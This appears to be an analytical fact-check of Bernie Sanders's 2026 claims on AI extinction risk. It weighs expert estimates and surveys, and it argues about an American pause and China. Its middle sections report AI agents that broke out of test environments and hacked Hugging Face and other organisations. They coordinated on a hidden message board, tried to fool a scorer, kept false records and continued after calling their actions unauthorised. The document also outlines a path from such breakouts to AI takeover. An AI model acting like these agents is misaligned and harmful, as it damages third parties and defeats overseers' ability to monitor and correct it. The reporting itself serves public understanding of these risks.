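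Hinton's estimate comes from a BBC radio interview in December 2024. The interviewer asked whether he still saw a one in ten chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years, and he answered "10 to 20 per cent". Sanders often quotes the figure without the thirty-year period, which makes the danger sound more immediate. Spread evenly over that period, the risk is between 0.3 and 0.8 per cent a year.

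Hinton has also said that his own instinct is to put the risk above 50 per cent. He said he gives a lower number, the one most quoted in this debate, because other people he respects are less worried. In his *Wall Street Journal* article, Sanders wrote only that Hinton saw "a real chance" of AI wiping out humanity, which fairly describes either estimate.

Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton. Sanders often quotes his remark that "we're playing with fire" and do not yet know how to stop machines from turning against us. Bengio attached no probability to that remark, but in 2023 he told Australia's ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophe at around 20 per cent, without saying that it would kill everyone. He has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that would have no goals of its own,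 and in January 2026 he said this work had made him much more optimistic.

Hinton and Bengio both want to stop the development of superintelligence for now. They signed the October 2025 statement that Sanders quotes in his March bill. Bengio had also signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but Hinton did not because he thought a pause was unrealistic.

### Musk and Amodei

Musk, who founded xAI, said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton's estimate of 10 or 20 per cent. A year later, on Joe Rogan's podcast, he spoke of a 20 per cent chance of "annihilation". Both times he added that a good outcome was more likely. Sanders's office has quoted him as saying that he has "a lot of AI nightmares" and would slow AI down if he could.

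Musk also signed the 2023 pause letter, in the same month that he incorporated xAI to build the kind of model the pause would have covered. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that on the day in November 2026 when Wang warned about losing control, Musk was boasting on X about the superintelligence plans of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. He may sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and still want to be the one who builds it. That makes him a credible source for Sanders's claim that the companies are racing, but a poor guide to how anyone should respond.

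*Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sanders cited Amodei's January 2026 remark that AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to control". Amodei made the remark in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, while arguing against people who think AI could never go rogue. He also argued against those who think disaster is inevitable, and he didn't accept that it was even probable.

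Amodei's best-known estimate is a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which he gave at an Axios event in September 2025. He didn't define the phrase, and his essay covers dangers that would leave most people alive, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to keep power. He supports compulsory waiting periods and government limits on the pace of AI development, but not a general pause or a permanent ban.

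### Wang and Christiano

Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI and became head of Meta's superintelligence laboratory in 2025. He posted his warning on X on 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes his view that models will clearly be intelligent enough "to automate all of AI research".

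Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans in every field. People could prevent either one. He gave no probability and didn't mention extinction in either remark. After a backlash he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model by some months. He has not asked for a pause or a ban, but he criticized the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to make it safe. Sanders could have used that criticism to defend the ban, since a ban makes sense only if people can choose not to build superintelligence.

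Of the experts Sanders cited, Christiano has thought about these questions for longest and been clearest about what his numbers mean. He once led OpenAI's alignment research and later worked on AI safety for the US government. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that there was "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His reasoning starts from the automation of AI research, which he thinks could take from several months to several years and could then set off recursive self-improvement.

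He also said that if people built superintelligence without stronger alignment methods, he would expect them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published that passage in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026).

In November Christiano gave several probabilities, and it is easy to mix them up:

- He put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
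- He saw "maybe 20 percent" that within a year people would be dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage because of misaligned AI.
- He put the chance of a takeover near 50 per cent over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).
- He called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

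The second and fourth come from a lecture that Wilkins (2026) covers in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. Wilkins opens by suggesting that the best odds of avoiding a world-ending takeover in the next year or so may be a coin toss. Christiano gave those odds for the most reckless path, and his estimate of the risk in the coming year was far lower.

None of these is a probability of extinction. In a 2023 essay on his views about "doom", Christiano estimated a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance that most humans would die because of one. If he still thinks about half of takeovers would kill most people, his 10 per cent estimate for next year implies about a 5 per cent chance of most people dying, and a smaller chance of extinction.

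He comes closer than the other company figures to supporting a pause. Constantin quotes him as saying of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." Sanders's bill wouldn't quite stop this work, because its pause depends on the compute used to train a model, and researchers can test new algorithms on small models well below the threshold. The bill's ban on systems that automate AI research would come closer to what he wants.

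### The statement by "more than 1,000 scientists"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,171 signatures from employees of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories include several chief scientists, but also people who are not scientists, such as Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Anthropic's head of public benefit. Amodei also signed it, so Sanders's list counts him twice. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day of publication, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

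The phrase "more than 1,000 scientists" is in Curi's summary and may be her wording. But Sanders has overstated signatories' expertise before. His office described the people who signed the 2023 pause letter as "industry leaders and scientists", while Sanders called them "AI experts" in the *Wall Street Journal*. The signatories included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang.

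The statement is milder than its place in the speech suggests. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI's abilities will grow faster than people can understand or control. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", because the world may need "the option to buy time". They don't mention extinction, and as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they don't call for a stop or a pause. Some individual signatories go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

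Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so it was never likely to demand that OpenAI stop. Still, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a request for the means to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary", and people who thought that would never be necessary would have had little reason to sign. The statement is good evidence that many of those who build AI take loss of control seriously, but not that they support Sanders's bill.

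### "A significant chance of eliminating our species"

Sanders also said that AI's creators see "a significant chance of eliminating our species". The table compares this claim with the clearest figure that each person he named has given.

| Person | Probability | Of what | By when | Position on a pause or ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10 to 20% | Human extinction | Within 30 years of 2024 | Ban on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe |
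| Bengio | About 20% | A catastrophe | Not stated | The same ban; also signed the 2023 pause letter |
| Musk | About 20% | "Annihilation" | Not stated | Signed the 2023 pause letter; still building |
| Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Not stated | Neither; wants a slower pace |
| Wang | None given | Loss of control | Not stated | Neither |
| Christiano | About 10% | An AI takeover | Within a year | Stop work on better algorithms now |

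Sanders's line is true of Hinton and Musk, since a one-in-ten chance of extinction is significant. It is a fair guess about Bengio and Christiano, but it goes beyond what Amodei and Wang have said. It also doesn't describe AI's creators in general, since it leaves out pioneers such as Yann LeCun, who thinks the idea is nonsense.

Sanders overstated the experts' views more clearly in another line of the speech. Faisal reports that Sanders called it "insane" to keep building a technology that many of the most knowledgeable people "say we cannot control". Amodei said "difficult to control", and he thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. Wang and Christiano were talking about systems that nobody has built yet. This matters for policy because a problem that is merely difficult justifies a pause better than a permanent ban.

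Sanders also made a more careful claim that every expert he named could agree with. According to Giella, he told the Senate that there was "a real possibility" of AI escaping human control and threatening humanity's existence.

### What other AI researchers think

Sanders chose these experts because they are worried, so their views don't show how common the worry is. A large public statement from May 2023 helps a little. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said in a single sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were the first two signatories, and TIME reported that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis had also signed. The sentence gives no probability, so someone who thought the risk was 1 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who thought it was 50 per cent.

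The October 2025 statement on superintelligence was much more demanding, and the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it. The Daily Beast counted more than 2,000 signatories, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon. Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, put the number above 29,000. Anyone could sign, so the total measures the campaign's reach rather than scientists' opinion.

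A survey does better because the researchers choose whom to ask. For the large survey that people usually cite, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a California research group, wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They received 2,778 replies, a 15 per cent response rate. They randomly split most respondents into three groups and asked each group a slightly different question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

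| What would cause it | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer was 5 per cent, with half of the respondents above it and half below. The mean was 19 per cent because a minority gave very large numbers. A journalist can truthfully report either figure, depending on whether they want to calm or alarm readers. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, and it is a quarter to a half of Hinton's figure. It covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so the typical figure for extinction alone must be 5 per cent or lower.

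About 68 per cent of these researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Sanders could have used this result to show that the fear extends beyond a few famous pessimists.

The low response rate leaves room for doubt, because people who worry about AI may be keener to answer questions about it. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if nobody who ignored the survey agreed with them, they would make up about 6 per cent of everyone it reached, which is a small minority but still a cause for concern when the possible harm is so severe.

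The survey is also three years old. Its respondents had seen GPT-4, but not the systems that now prove famous theorems and write most of the leading companies' code. Some of them have probably become more worried since then, as Christiano has, though Bengio has become less worried.

### How to read these numbers

Every figure here is a personal judgement. None can be calculated from past cases, as an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire, because AI has never caused human extinction. Christiano warned in his 2023 essay that he might say 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, without having learned anything in between.

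These estimates depend too much on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey, the median for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction through AI of any kind. These medians are inconsistent, because the second risk includes the first. Mentioning control presumably made respondents picture a specific scenario that felt likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Their median answer was about 5 per cent when they answered in percentages, but less than one in a million when they answered in odds and could see examples of other rare events. Most people have no settled opinion about small probabilities, and 5 per cent is often just the smallest number that comes to mind.

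Being an expert in AI does not make someone an expert on extinction risk. A 2025 survey of 111 AI professionals by Severin Field found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the basic arguments for expecting AI to be dangerous. According to this argument, an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. Those least familiar with the safety literature tended to be the least worried. This may be because the arguments are convincing, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read them.

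Professional forecasters have put the risk much lower. In 2022 the same institute brought AI experts together for months of debate with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. By the end, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other. But the superforecasters have since done badly at predicting AI progress. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' extinction estimate to others, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

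Estimates therefore range from well under 1 per cent to more than 50 per cent, and averaging them would not produce a measurement. Someone who says that extinction is certain, or that it is impossible, is claiming to know more than researchers in the field do.

### Whether a low probability is enough

Bengio told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2025 that extinction is so bad that even a 1 per cent chance of it would be unacceptable. A 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is equivalent to 80 million deaths on average, roughly the toll of the Second World War. On this view, Sanders's argument doesn't depend on Hinton's estimate, since the median researcher's estimate is already five times the level Bengio calls unacceptable.

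A common objection is that this reasoning would justify any expense to prevent any imagined end of the world, however unlikely. That is a problem for people who count everyone who might ever live, because the number at stake becomes so large that almost no probability is too small to matter. Bengio avoids the problem if he counts only people alive now, because a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then mean an average loss of about eight lives, and nobody would halt an industry to prevent that.

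A better objection is that stopping has deadly risks of its own. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at one in 30 over the next century, or about one in 3,000 a year. If a safe superintelligence would end that danger completely, which is a generous assumption, a one-year pause would expose humanity to it for one more year. To be worthwhile, the pause would need to cut the risk from AI by more than one in 3,000, from Ord's estimate of 10 per cent to less than 9.97 per cent. That is a small reduction, so Bengio's argument still holds for a short pause that does any real good.

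It supports a permanent ban less strongly. Over a century, the risk from pandemics alone adds up to about 3 per cent, close to the 5 per cent that the median researcher gave for AI. A country that permanently gave up superintelligence would be swapping one risk for another of similar size, unless it found a different way to stop the pandemics.

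## Whether AI systems are escaping human control

AI systems have escaped human control for days at a time, but there is no known case in which people noticed and could not shut the system down. Sanders is therefore right that AI has begun to escape its makers, though only in brief and limited episodes. The permanent loss of control he fears would require several further steps that nobody has observed.

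### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by acting on a computer, for instance by running programs. Nobody told these agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that limit hacking by its public models so that it could measure the full ability of the models it was testing.

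OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some were impossible because of mistakes in their design, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but on 8 July one of them set up a message board and asked for help.

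OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

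In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents had attacked it mainly to learn about the test's automatic scorer so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

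The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and collected credentials for internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which traced about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. Safety filters blocked its staff from analysing the attack with leading commercial AI models, so they used a Chinese model that they could run themselves.

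### How long OpenAI failed to notice

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, locked the agents out and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, when other agents were breaking into one of its own research clusters. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

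OpenAI had missed earlier signs too. An agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, during training. Later that month, an internal team saw unauthorised messages and forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The staff who repaired the system wiped the message board without understanding what it was, and the tests resumed.

Afterwards OpenAI locked away the prototype, paused some training and held back its largest planned training run. It now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate after studying this attack,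 so the monitoring may do less well against an unfamiliar one. Another agent escaped from a training environment in September.

The investigators could not check all of this. They spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and agreed that the company could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, says in *'Warning shots' for AI* that there is still no independent account of the later break-in at OpenAI itself.

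### What Sanders got right and wrong

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office gave the main numbers correctly in its September release. It described "over 1,000 AI agents" and "tens of thousands of secret messages", and said OpenAI took "nearly two weeks" to discover the breach. Eleven days passed between the first message on the July board and OpenAI's alarm. The delay was almost ten weeks if counted from the first message in May, so Sanders could have cited a longer one.

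Sanders's release lists "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" among the agents' secret messages, but Wijk and colleagues show that it came from one agent's private reasoning.

The word "secret" also needs some qualification. Axios correctly reported that the models tried to hide their cheating, but they were mostly trying to hide it from the automatic scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of what an agent had done, all small-scale. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the investigation that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". That is only partly reassuring, because people may rely on the same records.

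Sanders's office also said that the AI systems were "violating the law". Schneier asks why the government has not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to the conviction of the student who deliberately released it. But a prosecutor would have a hard case against OpenAI, because the act mostly punishes intentional access and nobody at the company meant to enter Hugging Face's systems.

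The release's largest exaggeration was its claim that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged their AI "escaping human control". The description fits OpenAI's case well but is misleading about Anthropic's.

### The cases at Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations' systems in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. In the worst case, the models accessed several hundred rows of a company's real data.

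The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised a real company's system and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then decided it was not, partly because it took the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as proof that the setting was staged. The newest, a research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging but warned that three cases are too few to show a trend.

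Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth break-in, from January, that the company's first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the Meta and Anthropic cases, unlike OpenAI's, to configuration errors. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much as other companies' models had, and Meta promised a full account.

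In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for dangers, agents also took actions against real targets that the institute had not approved. This happened in 10 of 122 test runs, 80,000 Hours reports. METR has documented dozens more such cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. None of the known cases has caused major damage.

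### Loss of control or poor security

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, sees the Hugging Face attack as an early loss of control. Giving her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot".

The other interpretation is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test badly. It gave hacking agents impossible tasks, switched off their safeguards and didn't watch them closely. A reader replying to Cotra asked why OpenAI had not used computers with no internet connection at all. Another reader thought the agents were simply trying hard to finish their task.

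OpenAI's own figures give the second reading considerable support. The 198 unsolved exercises accounted for 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board during the attack. OpenAI later found that giving its models the instructions and software that surround its public products could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. The agents were also trying only to get a passing score.

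Poor security doesn't explain why the agents kept going after identifying reasons to stop. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to find a solution. Another hesitated until a different agent posted permission that it had no authority to give. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect access that might be useful to the group. Agents also ended their own runs early, risking failure, to gather information for the others. OpenAI had not taught them to cooperate this way and thinks the habit spread from training in which agents were allowed to work together. Unauthorised communication also became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the prototype.

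In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) worries more broadly that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people. The agents clearly coordinated quickly, but often poorly. They got in one another's way, and one group complained that another had ignored its requests to pause. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

Both readings are partly right. Better security would probably have prevented the attack, but by containing agents that were willing to break out. For several days, OpenAI couldn't direct or correct its agents because it didn't know what they were doing, though it could still shut them down. The Anthropic cases fit the security explanation better because those models were told that nothing they could reach was real, but one model carried on after recognising that what it had reached was real.

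### How often agents misbehave and how fast they improve

Incidents show what AI systems can do, but the reviews that followed the July attack give only a rough idea of how often they do it. Agents acted against real targets in about 8 per cent of the UK institute's runs, while Claude models broke into real systems in about 0.004 per cent of the runs that Anthropic first reviewed. The two figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while the institute's 19 unapproved actions, as 80,000 Hours lists them, include an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured suggests that developers can also change the rate a great deal.

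Even a low rate of breakout attempts can be dangerous when a company runs enough agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the July experiments. If one run in a thousand led to an attempt, 10,000 runs would produce about ten. In July, one agent's message board drew in more than a thousand other agents.

METR measures ability instead. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. If horizons double every 3.6 months, then:

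horizon in t months = horizon now × 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

After a year, the horizon would be about ten times as long, so models that could complete an eight-hour task would be able to complete an 80-hour one, or two working weeks. At the seven-month doubling time that Sanders quoted in February, the horizon would be only a little more than three times as long.

An agent that can work alone for weeks could do more harm before anyone noticed, so growth at either rate supports Sanders's sense of urgency. But the time horizon doesn't measure whether a model will misbehave, and an agent that has to avoid setting off any alarm would need to succeed far more than half the time. The tasks used to measure it also have checkable answers, unlike much of what an AI would need to do to take over a company or a country.

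### AI-designed viruses

Sanders's office also warned in September that people had recently used AI "to create new viruses", and that this showed AI could help develop bioweapons that might kill tens of millions. His office did not name a study. The best-known example is from September 2025, when Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, reported that they had used AI to write complete virus genomes. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked.

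All 16 were bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. The researchers based them on a phage that biologists have studied for decades, and kept viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the AI's training data. They hoped the work would lead to treatments for bacterial infections that resist antibiotics. A mixture of their phages overcame resistance in three strains of *E. coli*.

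AI has been used to create new viruses, as Sanders's office says, but concluding that it could create a bioweapon is an extrapolation. To cause a pandemic, a virus would have to evade the human immune system and spread from person to person, and the study tested neither ability. In 2002, scientists built a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence without AI, so the ability to make dangerous viruses is older than these models. AI could add to the danger by helping less skilled people make such viruses or by producing new designs.

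This danger also doesn't depend on AI escaping human control, since a terrorist could use an obedient model. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA would help stop that terrorist whether or not Congress paused AI. The virus claim matters to Sanders's argument about extinction mainly because an uncontrolled AI might use a virus to kill people.

### From a break-in to human extinction

Cotra describes how an incident like July's could lead to a takeover. Agents would first keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company, then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of its research. They could seize power once governments and armed forces depended on their systems. The table also includes extinction, which Cotra doesn't discuss.

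| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Agents break out of their limits without being told to | Observed |
| Agents cooperate on aims that nobody gave them | Observed, in pursuit of a test score |
| Agents hide what they are doing from people | Partly observed; they mostly tried to fool a scorer |
| Agents keep running secretly while people look for them | Not observed |
| Agents gain control of a company's AI research | Extrapolation |
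| Agents take power from governments | Extrapolation, and disputed |
| Everyone dies | Extrapolation, and disputed |

Cotra wrote at the end of August that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, agents would probably be able to keep themselves running secretly. They would also need a reason to do it. The July agents gathered access and resources, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, but some gave up their own runs instead of trying to avoid shutdown. An agent that cared more about the group than about itself could still try to keep the group going.

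An AI system could take over a company's research more easily if AI already did most of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of danger. AI companies can still keep people in charge of the research, though competition gives them a reason to check less of it.

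Narayanan and Kapoor object that people will hand over power only slowly, and their objection is strongest at the step from a company to a government. The July agents got past limits that OpenAI had set, but those limits protected a research system. An army can require a human to approve each use of a weapon, and nobody has shown that an AI could get around that requirement. Cotra answers that governments may come to depend on AI so heavily that such approval means little.

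Even a successful AI takeover would not necessarily kill anyone. An AI trying to keep running would need electricity, chips and repairs, which people now provide, so killing everyone would be self-defeating until robots could do that work. People who fear extinction reply that an AI could wait until robots were ready. It might then kill people to stop them from interfering or to take the land and energy they depend on.

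Much of the disagreement over the odds comes from the four steps nobody has observed. If each has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent each it is about 41 per cent, and at 20 per cent each it is less than 0.2 per cent. The July attack is a good reason to raise the estimate for agents staying hidden, because OpenAI missed more than a thousand agents that were barely trying to hide from people. It is very weak evidence about whether an AI that had taken power would kill everyone.

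## Whether an American pause would reduce the danger

An American pause of up to about a year would probably reduce the danger from AI, if companies used the time to make their systems safer and harder to steal. A longer one could increase the danger unless China stopped too, because Chinese developers would probably catch up in about a year. Sanders's pause has no end date, so his plan depends on reaching an agreement with China within about a year.

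### The China objection

Sanders's bill would stop American companies but not Chinese ones. Opponents fear that China would then build superintelligence first, perhaps with weaker safeguards. LawAI, a research institute on AI and the law, traces the current form of this argument to R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Until then, the United States had seemed comfortably ahead. Many people concluded from R1 that China could match the best American models, and that the United States had to race harder or face disaster.

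Some evidence supports the worry about safeguards. In September 2025, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. But the test measured how easily people could misuse the models. It is weak evidence of which country's AI is more likely to escape control, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American.

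People who want to slow down reply that American companies are the fastest developers, so stopping them would delay the first dangerous system, whoever built it. Lifland thinks a pause would also show China that the United States was serious about a deal. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that China might slow down voluntarily because it wants safe AI too. If China didn't slow down and its dominance looked imminent, the United States could speed up again.

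A simple formula helps to show what the two sides disagree about:

total risk = (chance the US is first × risk if it is) + (chance China is first × risk if it is)

As an invented example, suppose that without a pause the United States has a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence before China, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if the United States is first and 30 per cent if China is first. The total risk is then 21 per cent. If a pause halved the American risk, it would lower the total as long as China's chance of being first stayed below 55 per cent. If it cut the American risk only to 18 per cent, China's chance would have to stay below 25 per cent. A pause that makes American AI much safer can therefore reduce the total risk even if the United States loses some of its lead. This calculation leaves out what an authoritarian government might do with a superintelligence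 that obeyed it, which is one of Amodei's main reasons for opposing a halt.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates put Chinese developers between four months and a year behind American ones. Lifland and Halstead's group gives four to eight months. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023.

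China would probably need longer than that to catch up if American companies stopped, because its developers use American algorithms and train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up after an American halt. Their estimate is an informed guess, but it is the most useful figure in this dispute because it sets a rough limit on how long the United States can safely stop alone.

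China also relies on American chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought roughly 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies stopped both the smuggling and the distillation, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would profit from tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, but its argument also helps Sanders, because a longer lead would allow a longer pause.

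In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks America's lead in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one, matters more than its lead in models. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally good. An American company that lost some ground could therefore recover it. But Parrack is defending a cap on research that would let companies keep selling AI and improving it slowly. Under a full halt, the extra chips would not help American research until the halt ended.

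China may not be racing to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of staying one or two years behind, with the help of smuggled chips and copied technology, and winning by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. If that is right, a short American pause would hurt the United States less than Trump fears. But if the Chinese government doesn't expect superintelligence, it also has little reason to sign a treaty against it.

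### What a year could buy

If the new department took as long to issue its rules as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did, Sanders's pause would last two and a half years. China would probably need less than half that time to catch up, and the pause would continue even after it did. Congress could fix this by having the pause end after a year unless China had joined it.

The best use of a pause may be to improve security. American companies are far from able to keep out foreign spies, so a faster race could produce better models for China to steal. Lifland and colleagues think that slowing research while improving security might lengthen the American lead. Parrack agrees, and notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A company that went more slowly and avoided such setbacks might lose little time overall.

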